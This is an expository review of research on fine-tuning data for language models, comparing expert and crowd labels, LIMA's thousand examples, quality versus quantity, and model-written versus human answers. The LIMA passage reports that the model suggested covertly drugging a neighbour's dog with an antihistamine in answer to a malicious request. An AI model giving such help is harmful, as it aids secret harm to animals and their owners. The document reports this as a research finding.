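Voting worked better on the easier task, even though two students misunderstood it and marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral". Agreement collapsed in two of the five batches of sentences, which suggests that the two students worked on different batches, where the other two people outvoted each of them. The model trained on the students' labels still scored 85.7. Crowds have also done well on another task with a fixed list of choices, marking words as nouns, verbs and so on. In *Experiments with crowdsourced re-annotation of a POS tagging data set*, Hovy, Plank and Søgaard found that models trained on crowd workers' labels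 did as well as models trained on experts' labels.

The size of the expert's advantage also depends on the model. On the harder restaurant task, the expert's labels beat the crowd's by 6.0 points with Llama, but by 8.9 and 12.7 points with two methods based on T5, a much smaller model. When the researchers put 50 labelled examples in Gemma's prompt instead of fine-tuning a model, Gemma scored 65.6 with its own labels and 63.4 with the expert's, probably because the same model had produced the labels and was using them.

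The study probably overstates the advantage of expert labelling. The expert revised the labels of an existing dataset instead of labelling from scratch, and had helped to check that dataset when it was made. The expert accepted 1,333 labels, changed 92 and removed 10, so the "expert" set includes several people's work and at least two rounds of checking.

The test labels also came from two people with similar experience. They had to work out detailed rules for which words to mark, for example in job titles, and they agreed much more closely in the last batch than in the first. A model trained on the expert's labels could learn the same conventions, while one trained on the crowd's labels could lose points for marking "the waiter" instead of "waiter". This may partly explain why the gap was under one point on the easier task, which involved no phrases.

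### Opposite results in medicine

The expert in the restaurant study was not a chef, so the study tested familiarity with a labelling task rather than professional knowledge. Medicine should be a better test of that knowledge. In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2016) found that a crowd could match people with medical training.

Researchers took 975 sentences from the abstracts of medical papers and marked two terms in each, such as a drug and a disease. Annotators labelled how the sentence related the two terms, for example whether it said that one caused or treated the other. Each sentence was labelled by one third-year medical student, for about $2.00, and by fifteen crowd workers, for $0.66 in total. The researchers then trained a classifier, a model that only chooses labels, on each set. For causes, it scored 64.2 with the crowd's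 labels and 63.8 with the students'. For treatments, the crowd's lead was larger but not statistically significant.

The crowd did well because 15 people labeled each sentence. When the researchers used the label of only one randomly chosen worker per sentence, the score for causes fell to 48.3. Having 15 labels also shows how doubtful a sentence is. For one sentence, seven workers chose "diagnose" and three chose "treat". These votes gave scores of 0.84 for diagnosis and 0.36 for treatment, on a scale where 1 means that everyone chose that relation and no other. The researchers treated scores of 0.5 or more as positive examples and the rest as negative. They gave clear cases more weight in training, whereas every label from a medical student had the same weight, however doubtful the sentence.

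The 0.5 threshold gave the crowd-trained classifier its best result. The lead for causes was only 0.4 points, so the choice of threshold could have determined which classifier came out ahead, and it is safer to treat the result as a tie.

The two groups made different mistakes. The medical students sometimes labelled what they knew instead of what the sentence said. For example, one sentence said only that somebody had first described a relation between haemophilia and a joint disease, but students labelled it as a statement of cause because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease. Crowd workers were more easily misled by a relation elsewhere in the sentence. When a sentence described antivirals and antibiotics as treatments for influenza, some of them chose "treat" for the relation between antivirals and antibiotics. Fifteen workers rarely all make the same mistake, so other workers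 could outvote one who was wrong, but the medical students' labels had no such check.

Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, found by contrast that experts' labels produced a better model than the crowd's. Crowd workers and experts with advanced medical training read abstracts of clinical trials and highlighted every phrase that described a treatment being studied. With labels for 1,000 randomly chosen abstracts, the model scored 67.0 when trained on the experts' labels and 60.5 when trained on the crowd's. Using the crowd's labels for the full set of nearly 5,000 abstracts raised the score only to 65.3.

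The crowd's mistakes were mostly omissions. Of what the crowd-trained model highlighted, 78.6% was correct, compared with 70.8% for the expert-trained model. But the crowd-trained model found only 49.2% of what it should have, compared with 63.5% for the expert-trained model. Someone searching for every trial of a drug would prefer the expert-trained model, though the crowd-trained one might suit a reader who wanted few false alarms.

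Yang and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because their own task was harder and partly because the experts in the earlier study were only medical students. The students' inexperience is not a complete explanation, because a senior physician also knows that haemophilia damages joints and could make the same mistake about that sentence. The difference between the tasks probably matters more. A careful reader can often tell from the grammar whether a sentence states a cause, but may need medical knowledge to see that an abbreviation in a trial report is the name of a drug.

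### Experts who know the rules

An annotator may also do well because they know exactly what the developer wants. In *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*, Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Flan-T5, to read a product review and list what the customer had successfully used the product for. For a cheap e-reader, the answer might be "research" and "keeping in touch when away from home". Many reviews don't mention any use.

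Seven of the researchers served as the experts. They discussed the task and its rules at length, then labelled 2,000 reviews at about 100 an hour each. Two commercial labelling firms and two language models labelled the same reviews. The researchers scored each trained model by how closely the meaning of its answers matched the test labels, giving equal weight to reviews with and without uses. The model scored 59.8 when trained on the experts' labels, and 29.6 and 17.9 when trained on the firms'.

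The firms' workers also missed uses, finding them in 24% and 18% of the reviews, while the experts found them in about 30%. These workers were not an anonymous crowd, since the researchers chose the firms for their record and could contact them directly. But the researchers had invented the task and written the test labels, so their advantage shows how much it helps to know the rules, and perhaps how hard those rules are to write down. It gives little evidence of whether knowing the products helps.

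The model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 61.8, statistically equivalent to the model trained on the experts' labels. GPT-4 had some help from the experts, because the researchers chose its prompt by comparing its answers with expert labels on 252 other reviews. When GPT-4 labelled the same 100 reviews six times, its answers were almost identical, while the experts often disagreed with one another. The model trained on GPT-4's labels was better at telling whether a review mentioned any use, but the model trained on the experts' labels described the uses more accurately.

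Language models may do worse at specialist labelling. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, compared several models' labels with those of experts in finance, law and biomedicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the experts 68.7% of the time on average, ranging from 47.0% to 86.5% across datasets. Today's models are much stronger, and the researchers did not test whether another model trained on these labels would perform well.

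### Using experts and crowds together

A developer with a small budget can buy a few expert labels and use crowd labels for the rest. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation*, tested this on finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. Forty-seven crowd workers had labelled 5,985 sentences, about three workers to a sentence. Experts had also labelled every sentence, so the researchers could vary how many expert labels the model received.

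Adding the crowd's labels raised the score from 72.4 to 75.0 when expert labels covered 1% of the sentences (about 60), but lowered it from 79.3 to 75.9 when they covered 5%. The paper's text states that the crowd's labels also helped at 5%, but its own scores contradict this. Simple pooling treats crowd and expert labels as equally reliable, and the crowd's labels greatly outnumbered the experts'.

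The researchers then built a model that learns each annotator's habits separately and predicts labels as the expert would. With this model, adding the crowd's labels improved on expert labels alone at every level of expert labelling. The gain was 8.6 points when experts had labelled 1% of the sentences, 5.0 points at 5%, 3.0 points at 25% and 0.5 points at 100%.

Which texts the experts label also matters. Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict which sentences would confuse crowd workers, and had experts label the 1,000 abstracts with the most such sentences. A model trained on these labels and the crowd's labels for the remaining abstracts scored 70.3, compared with 68.3 when experts labelled 1,000 random abstracts instead. Without the crowd's labels for the easier abstracts, the hard ones worked no better than random abstracts.

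### Who decides which answer is correct?

These experiments score models against test labels that experts usually write. This is reasonable when there is a fact to get right, such as whether a word is the name of a drug, but less so when experts and crowdworkers have different but defensible standards. In that case, a model scores higher if its annotators share the standards of the people who wrote the test labels.

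Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared expert and amateur labels for hate speech in 6,909 tweets. The experts were feminist and anti-racism activists, and the amateurs were crowd workers whose labels Waseem combined by majority vote. The model trained on expert labels scored about 91, and the one trained on amateur labels scored about 86. But Waseem seems to have tested each model on labels from its own group, so the scores come from different tests. The activists' test was also easier in one respect, because they found no racism or sexism in 84% of the tweets, compared with 72% for the amateurs. A model that always answered "neither" would therefore be right more often on the activists' labels.

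Dumitrache and colleagues tried to build a test that favoured neither the crowd nor the medical student. They used the label the two had given when they agreed, chose the label themselves when the two disagreed, and removed sentences they couldn't decide on. This is fairer than letting one group label the whole test, but the researchers had developed the crowdsourcing method they were testing, and they knew it was meant to handle the kind of ambiguous sentence they removed.

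The choice of judges can change which system seems best. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared crowd workers' ratings of machine translations with those of professional translators who marked individual errors. The two methods ranked the translation systems quite differently. Only the professionals' error marking showed a large gap between human and machine translations. Professionals who used simpler rating methods did not find this gap, so the format of the judgement mattered as well as the judge's skill.

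The table gives the main scores out of 100. The studies measured performance differently, so scores are comparable only within a row, and the hate speech study's scores are not comparable even within a row.

| Task | Crowd | Expert | Other training labels | Who wrote the test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant opinions, topic only (Donhauser and colleagues) | 85.6 | 86.4 | Students 85.7; Gemma 84.9 | Two people experienced in the task |
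| Restaurant opinions, topic and phrase | 65.5 | 71.5 | Students 69.3; Gemma 66.2 | The same two people |
| Medical causes (Dumitrache and colleagues) | 64.2 | 63.8 | One crowd worker 48.3 | Crowd and medical students, with researchers settling disputes |
| Medical treatments | 85.4 | 83.2 | One crowd worker 81.1 | As above |
| Treatments in trials, random abstracts (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5 | 67.0 | Experts on random abstracts, crowd on the rest 68.3 | Three medical experts |
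| Treatments in trials, hard abstracts | 58.5 | 66.7 | Experts on hard abstracts, crowd on the rest 70.3 | Three medical experts |
| Uses of products (Kohlenberg and colleagues) | Firms: 29.6 and 17.9 | 59.8 | GPT-4 61.8; GPT-3.5 54.1 | The researchers, who were also the experts |
| Names in news, experts on 1% (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.4 | 72.4 | Both pooled 75.0; both, with annotators modelled separately 81.0 | Experts |
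| Names in news, experts on 25% | 74.4 | 83.3 | Both pooled 78.8; both, with annotators modelled separately 86.3 | Experts |
| Hate speech (Waseem) | 86.4 | 91.2 | None | Apparently each group for itself |

Experts had the clearest advantage when annotators had to find something in a text without a list to choose from. Less skilled annotators overlooked drug treatments and product uses, and majority voting can't restore a label that most people left out. Crowds came closest to experts when they chose from a fixed list and several people labelled each item. None of these experiments kept the number of people per item, the time and the checking all equal between experts and crowds, so they can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

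### When people write whole texts

All the experiments in the table concern labels or short phrases, so they don't show whether a physician's full answer trains a chatbot better than a layperson's. Translation experiments come closer to testing this, because the annotators write whole sentences.

In *Systematic Comparison of Professional and Crowdsourced Reference Translations for Machine Translation* (2013), Zbib, Markiewicz and colleagues paid 26 workers on Mechanical Turk to translate Egyptian web forum posts that professionals had already translated into English. They then trained the same translation system on each version and measured its output with BLEU, a score that rises as more of the system's word sequences match those in a human translation. With 400,000 Arabic words of training text, the system scored 22.6 with the professionals' translations and 20.1 with the crowd's.

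The professionals' translations were better, but the crowd's were better value. The system did about as well with 400,000 words from the crowd as with 200,000 from professionals. Professionals charged 25 to 30 cents a word and the crowd 2.5 cents, so the crowd's translations cost $10,000 and the professionals' at least $50,000. The gap between systems trained on professional and crowd translations also narrowed to 0.7 points when the researchers added ten million words of translated text, mostly news. Training with this added text is more like fine-tuning a language model today, since pretraining has already supplied most of what the model needs.

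Part of the professionals' lead came from the test, because the main scores measured how closely the output matched professional translations, and the crowd's translations were about 10% shorter. When the researchers adjusted and scored both systems using professional and crowd translations together, both scores rose because the output had more ways to match, and the professionals' lead fell from 2.5 points to 1.2.

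In translation, however, the original text determines what to say. Someone who answers a question about chest pain has to choose which causes to mention and which warnings to give, and a physician's knowledge probably matters most in those choices. Few experiments seem to change only who writes such open-ended answers.

Comparing models trained on existing datasets of human answers is a poor way to test whether expert annotations produce better models, because the datasets differ in too many other ways. According to figures in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), answers in the OpenAssistant dataset are on average more than twice as long as those in databricks-dolly-15k, and the prompts are less than a third as long. If one dataset trains a better model, the improvement may have little to do with who wrote the answers.

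In *ExpertPrompting* (2023), a language model answered the questions used to train Alpaca, each in the role of a suitable specialist, such as a nutritionist for a question about diet. A model trained on these answers did better than Alpaca, which was trained on ordinary machine-written answers. This shows that changing only the answers can improve a model, but no human expert took part.

Researchers could already run a similar experiment on preference comparisons. MultiPref, a public dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) used to train reward models, contains four judgements for each pair of answers, made by workers with different levels of expertise. Researchers could train one reward model on the more expert judgements and another on the rest, using the same prompts and answers for both.

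To compare demonstrations, researchers would have to collect new answers from physicians and laypeople working under the same conditions. Physicians would need to judge the accuracy of the resulting models, and patients would need to judge whether they could understand and use the advice.

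## How much does quality matter compared with quantity?

A developer with $300,000 can buy about 1,000 expert demonstrations at roughly $300 each. A language model could write far more answers for the same money. Whether the smaller set trains a better model depends on what makes its answers good and on how much the base model already knows about the task.

### Five parts of quality

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and a textile conservator writes the demonstration. People might call that demonstration high-quality data for any of five reasons.

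| Part | In this example | How developers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The advice won't damage wool | Run the code, compare the result with a known answer, or have a person or model check each claim |
| Completeness | The answer says to test a hidden corner first | Grade it against a rubric; length is a cheap but crude substitute |
| Consistent style | It gives numbered steps, like the other answers in the set | Apply simple rules, such as removing answers that use "I", or have a model rate the tone |
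| Variety of prompts | The set also covers contracts, poems and bicycle repairs | Sort prompts by topic and remove near-duplicates |
| Difficulty | Wool needs gentler treatment than nylon | Have a model rate the prompt, or count how often a model fails on it |

A reviewer can judge whether an answer is correct and complete by reading it alone, but has to read many examples together to judge whether the whole set is consistent and varied.

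Filtering a dataset for quality can remove too many of its hardest examples. Meta's Llama 3 developers removed code answers that failed a strict check of correctness and style. Test scores fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many of the hardest prompts, whose answers failed most often. The developers recovered the loss by revising answers to those prompts until they passed. They also used two automatic measures of general quality, which often gave conflicting results for the same answer.

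### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument for a small dataset. They fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 examples and called the result LIMA.

| Source of the answers | Examples | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
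| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit stories | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing dataset | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 |

The paper's introduction mentions 250 manually written examples, but its table lists only 200 by the researchers. The other 50 are probably the ones from the existing dataset, some of which the researchers edited slightly. By these figures, the researchers wrote about a tenth of the answer text, and more than half came from wikiHow.

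The researchers put most of their effort into selecting examples. They took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the top answer if its score from users' votes was at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or long, used the first person or mentioned other answers. They chose the Reddit stories by hand. When they wrote answers themselves, they usually acknowledged the question first, because early tests suggested that a consistent format helped.

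Crowd workers then compared LIMA with five other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA's answer was judged at least as good in 46% of comparisons with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. These are strong results for a model trained on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning.

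The researchers used a smaller LLaMA model to study what made the training data effective. They trained it on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and, separately, on 2,000 unfiltered ones, then had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering raised the average grade by 0.5 points. The filters covered votes, length and style together, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. The model also did better when trained on Stack Exchange data than on wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something, though the two sites differ in other ways. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades.

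A few examples of a specific behaviour could improve it considerably. LIMA's training data contained no conversations with several exchanges, and the model failed to follow the conversation within three exchanges in 6 of 10 tests. After the researchers added 30 dialogues, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

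The original 1,000 examples also included 13 harmful requests that the researchers refused in part or in full. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a barking dog's food without the neighbours noticing, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it. The researchers reported no results for a version trained without the 13 refusals, so it is unclear how much they contributed to LIMA's safe responses.

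### Why LIMA says little about experts

Three-quarters of LIMA's examples came from websites where almost anyone can contribute, and users' votes decided which Stack Exchange answers were good enough. LIMA therefore depended heavily on crowd judgements, and the 200 answers the researchers wrote don't change this much. The researchers were experts in machine learning, but they drew their prompts from their own interests and those of their friends. They did not train a version without their own answers, or one in which other people answered the same prompts.

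The test may also have favored LIMA. A second group of the paper's authors wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they had been in close contact with the group that wrote training examples. The paper acknowledges that this left the two groups with some shared assumptions.

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models under similar conditions. When they used 1,000 examples from each dataset, LIMA's carefully selected examples gave no substantial advantage over random samples from Alpaca or UltraChat, whose answers are machine-written. Most of their 12 tests measured mathematics, code or factual knowledge, so the tests were less likely to detect the strengths of a dataset designed for pleasant conversation.

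The same study does support LIMA's claim about quantity. For three of the base models, Harada and colleagues compared 1,000 training examples with 20,000 and found no consistent gain in accuracy from the larger set. All the models had around 7 billion parameters, and a larger one might make better use of the extra data.

### Does fine-tuning only teach style?

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a physician's demonstration helps a model present medical knowledge it already has, and a few demonstrations should be enough.

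In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24%. A judge can evidently reward a chatbot's style even when its answer is wrong, which is a reason to be careful with LIMA's own results.

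The researchers also sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. Training on a hundred mathematics examples fixed most formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to 7,500. Across several tasks, scores rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.6. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells training data, but other groups have also found that improving reasoning takes more than a change of style.

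In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), researchers adjusted only a base model's last step, which computes the token scores. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this eliminated the toxic and harmful responses that two tests measured. But it raised accuracy on school mathematics only from 3.7% to 14.0%, well short of what full training achieved.

Comparing models one token at a time gives more mixed results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, had a large reasoning model write solutions, then checked at each position whether a much smaller model would have chosen the same token. The two mostly disagreed on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", especially at the start of sentences. These differences look stylistic, but the disagreement rate settled at around 30% in long answers, whereas between an ordinary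 chat model and its base model it kept falling as the answer went on. A small reasoning model trained on similar data rarely disagreed with the large one, so size doesn't explain the difference. A word like "wait" can also affect the reasoning by prompting the model to go back and check a step.

The dispute is partly about how good a model has to become before its training counts as more than superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a way to measure this. They define a task's complexity for a given base model as the length of the shortest program that brings the model to a chosen score. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of added weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that short programs are enough for many difficult tasks.

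The base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. That is about as much information as 15 of the 200-token answers in the earlier calculation. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. A smaller model, SmolLM3, reached its best score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes.

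These results support the hypothesis for good performance but not for the best possible performance. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after its developers' full fine-tuning and later training, although that training included problems from the same collection. The program's length also doesn't reflect the work of finding it. A developer might have to collect and pay for thousands of examples to discover which few are enough.

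New skills are even harder to explain as a change of style. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), researchers trained an image-capable model to answer questions about physical fields (quantities that vary across space, such as temperature). They trained it only on final answers, without reasoning.

| Training examples | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 450 | 1.68 |
| 900 | 4.06 |
| 2,250 | 45.90 |
| 4,500 | 47.65 |

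A thousand examples would have been nearly useless here, however well chosen for style. With the last doubling, scores on the types of question in the training data rose from 52.59 to 58.15, but scores on other types fell from 25.83 to 16.17, so the model was becoming more specialised.

### Better answers to the same prompts

Two months after LIMA, Meta released Llama 2, for which it had also chosen a smaller fine-tuning dataset. Meta had access to millions of examples from other organisations but found many of them too low in quality or too similar to one another, especially for conversation. Using several thousand examples from its own data vendors instead clearly improved the model, and Meta stopped collecting examples at 27,540.

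Meta did not publish scores for this comparison, and the vendors' examples differed from the public ones in more than quality. Annotators wrote them for the kind of assistant Meta wanted to build, so they may have helped for the same reason that InstructGPT's demonstrations did. Meta also noticed that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models, so buying human-written answers did not guarantee good ones.

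The developers then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model. To their surprise, the model's answers were often as good. This weakened the case for buying more demonstrations, because an annotator who writes no better than the model has little to teach it. Meta put more of its annotation effort into preference comparisons and eventually collected over 1.4 million of them, about 50 for every demonstration.

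A stronger writer can still make a large difference. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) kept the prompts the same and changed which model wrote the answers. They were studying AI feedback, in which a language model makes the preference comparisons. Developers commonly fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it further on comparisons made by the stronger GPT-4. For most base models, the second stage raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than ten percentage points.

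GPT-4's feedback had improved the models mostly by making up for a weak teacher model in the SFT stage. When the researchers skipped the feedback and fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's own answers, the results were as good or better. When they used GPT-4's answers from the start and then added its feedback, the feedback made little difference.

They illustrated the reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. A weak model usually gave answers around the 40th percentile, and a strong teacher around the 80th. Training the weak model on comparisons between its own answers could push it towards the better ones, but imitating the teacher improved it more, because almost none of its own answers were excellent.

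GPT-4 also judged the final test, which may have favoured models trained to write like GPT-4. The result is still some of the clearest evidence that better answers matter, because the prompts stayed the same. This evidence would apply to human experts only if they wrote better answers than the alternative. Sharma and colleagues warn that people writing at scale may lack the knowledge or motivation to produce excellent answers, even if they can recognise one.

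### More data and better data at once

Work on training models to reason has renewed the argument for large datasets. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes four generations of 7-billion-parameter models trained on reasoning written by stronger models. The tests below are a mathematics competition and a set of programming problems.

| Model | Training examples | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
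|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7% | 27.4% |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 25.3% | 38.8% |
| OpenThinker2 | about 1 million | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.2 million | 53.3% | 64.5% |

The dataset grew from 17,000 to 114,000 examples mostly by taking more questions from similar sources, so that step is good evidence that quantity matters. Between the last two generations, the dataset grew by only about a fifth, but the mathematics score rose by almost 15 points. Better questions and a different teacher model probably explain most of that gain.

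Guha and colleagues chose their final recipe by running more than 1,000 experiments, normally with 31,600 examples each. The choice of questions mattered a great deal. The average score across all subjects differed by 17.2 points between the best and worst sources of programming questions. Keeping only questions that a model rated as difficult, or that it answered at length, added about four to six points in programming and mathematics.

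Variety and correctness helped less than expected. Drawing programming questions from the best two sources gave an average score of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for the best 16, because the extra sources were weaker. Removing mathematics answers that GPT judged wrong gave an average of 40.0%, slightly below the 41.6% from removing answers at random. OpenCodeReasoning reported a similar result for code. A long solution with a wrong final answer may still contain many useful steps, and filtering tends to remove hard questions because their answers are more likely to be wrong. These results do not justify accepting mistakes in medical advice, where a patient may act only on the dose and the dose may be wrong.

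Careful selection can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. *DGPO* (2026) reports that LIMO, an earlier dataset of 817 curated examples, substantially improved a model's reasoning. In *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), researchers briefly trained a model on a small sample to estimate which questions were difficult and how they differed. They used these estimates to select 5,000 questions and generated answers to them. Training on this set matched the results of training on 89,000 filtered examples from an earlier OpenThoughts dataset. Training on 7,500 gave results 2.5% better.

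Selection usually starts from a large pool, which is expensive when experts write the answers. Discarding 49,000 of 50,000 machine-written answers wastes little money, but discarding 49,000 expert answers at $300 each would waste $14.7 million. It makes more sense to select the questions first, as the 5,000-example study did, and pay experts to answer only those.

*Less is More* (2026) used an automatic score of whether a summary matches its article to select 1,000 to 10,000 scientific summaries from a pool of 100,000. Models trained on the selected summaries did well compared with a model trained on all 100,000. However, one of the measures was the same score used to select the data, which may have favored the models trained on selected data. The model trained on the full set did best on a broader measure of writing quality.

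### New examples, repeated examples and extra answers

Training on a larger dataset usually takes more steps, and the extra steps may explain some of any improvement. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the number of steps the same and trained three base models on long written reasoning, with either 16 passes over 3,200 examples or one pass over 51,200. Training on the smaller set gave substantially better results on every test.

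Repetition seems to work less well when the reasoning is abbreviated. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) compares 64 passes over 6,000 examples with one pass over 384,000, using artificial multi-step problems. New examples helped more when the solutions combined or left out steps than when they showed every step. When the solutions left the steps implicit, repetition made the model worse. If this carries over to real tasks, a developer with a small budget should ask experts to write out their reasoning in full, since training on terse answers would take many more examples.

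A developer must also decide whether to pay for more questions or for several answers to each question. In *X-Coder* (2026), 64,000 programming tasks with one solution each trained a better model than 16,000 tasks with four solutions each, which beat 8,000 with eight. But Guha and colleagues found that several answers per question worked about as well as more questions, and sometimes better. Extra answers may be most useful when they take different approaches. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), models trained on solutions chosen for their different approaches scored 1.2% to 10.8% higher, in relative terms, after reinforcement learning than models trained on other selections. Paying a second expert to solve the same problem therefore makes more sense if that expert is likely to solve it differently.

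### Deciding when to stop

Software agents, which edit files and run programs over many steps, can benefit from a lot of data. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an agent solved 6.2% of software problems with no SFT examples and 57.8% with 60,000, and the gains slowed only after about 48,000. The steps it needed to finish also fell from about 115 to 94.

For such agents, quality filtering may matter more once the dataset is fairly large. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on randomly chosen records of agents' work with training on the highest-rated ones. Going from 500 to 1,000 records reduced the loss about 18 times as much as filtering did. By 2,000 records, the filtered set's advantage had grown from under 1% to 3.6%. These figures measure how well the model predicted good records, not how many tasks it completed.

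Narrow tasks often need much less data. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), researchers trained a model to identify information that texts share, that conflicts between them, or that appears in only one. A tenth of the training data produced a large improvement, and a quarter produced most of the total gain. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data generally matter more than its amount, and that adding more can reduce performance.

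A developer can look for this point by buying data in batches and testing the model after each one. If scores have risen and then levelled off, more of the same data will probably add little, though harder questions might still help. If scores have barely moved, it is harder to tell whether more data would help. In the physics experiment, going from 450 to 900 examples raised the score by only about two points, but adding the next 1,350 raised it by more than 40.

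## Why do models sometimes learn less from people than from other models?

A model can learn less from a person's correct answer than from another model's answer to the same question. In an early example, *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) compared human-written and GPT-4 solutions to the same 1,000 school mathematics problems as training data for Mistral-7B, a small chat model. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B solved 41.3% of new problems. Fine-tuning on the human solutions raised this only to 43.4%, while fine-tuning on GPT-4's solutions raised it to 59.7%.

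The researchers repeated the comparison on four other datasets and with a second model, Llama 2 13B. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved after training.

| Task | Mistral, human answers | Mistral, GPT-4's answers | Llama 2, human answers | Llama 2, GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 43.4% | 59.7% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Algebra | 20.6% | 30.2% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
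| Everyday reasoning | 68.0% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Python (HumanEval) | 32.3% | 36.6% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Python (MBPP) | 27.6% | 35.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

Llama 2 gained much less than Mistral, and on MBPP it gained almost nothing. On HumanEval, it solved one fewer problem when trained on Claude 3.5's answers than when trained on people's. After training on algebra, Llama 2 did better at school mathematics with the human solutions (36.0%) than with GPT-4's (35.0%) or Claude's (31.7%).

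Non-experts wrote some of the human solutions. For example, crowd workers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote the MBPP tasks. The human answers were also shorter, averaging 163 tokens in algebra compared with 329 for GPT-4's. The experiment therefore compares GPT-4 with the solutions available in public datasets, which may be well below a specialist's best work.

### Familiar and unfamiliar wording

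Ren and colleagues suggest that models learn better from text that is already familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. The cook's answer about rice had an average loss of 1.21, so its perplexity is about 3.4. This means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among about 3.4 equally likely tokens.

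People's answers have higher perplexity than models' answers. For Mistral, human-written algebra solutions had a perplexity of 5.8 and GPT-4's had 2.2. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports the same pattern for a small Llama model, with a median perplexity of 1.3 for its own text, 2.6 for other models' text and 7.0 for people's.

GPT-4's solutions were also longer, so perhaps they trained Mistral better because they showed more steps. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 add detail to the human solutions while keeping as much of their wording as possible. The expanded school mathematics solutions averaged 315 tokens, compared with 180 for GPT-4's own, but Mistral scored only 50.6% after training on them. On algebra it scored 22.3%, barely higher than with the original human solutions. Extra detail therefore explains only part of the difference.

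A second test kept the content the same and changed the wording. GPT-4 paraphrased its own answers, and the researchers put the more predictable version of each answer in one training set and the less predictable version in another. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra after training on the more predictable set and 23.1% after training on the other. This is the best evidence that familiarity matters, although the gap on everyday reasoning was only 2.0 points for Mistral and 0.1 for Llama 2.

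Familiar wording can help even without a stronger model. Mistral restated 1,000 human-written solutions to school mathematics problems in its own style. Only 737 of the restatements had the right final answer, but after training on those, Mistral still scored 51.0%.

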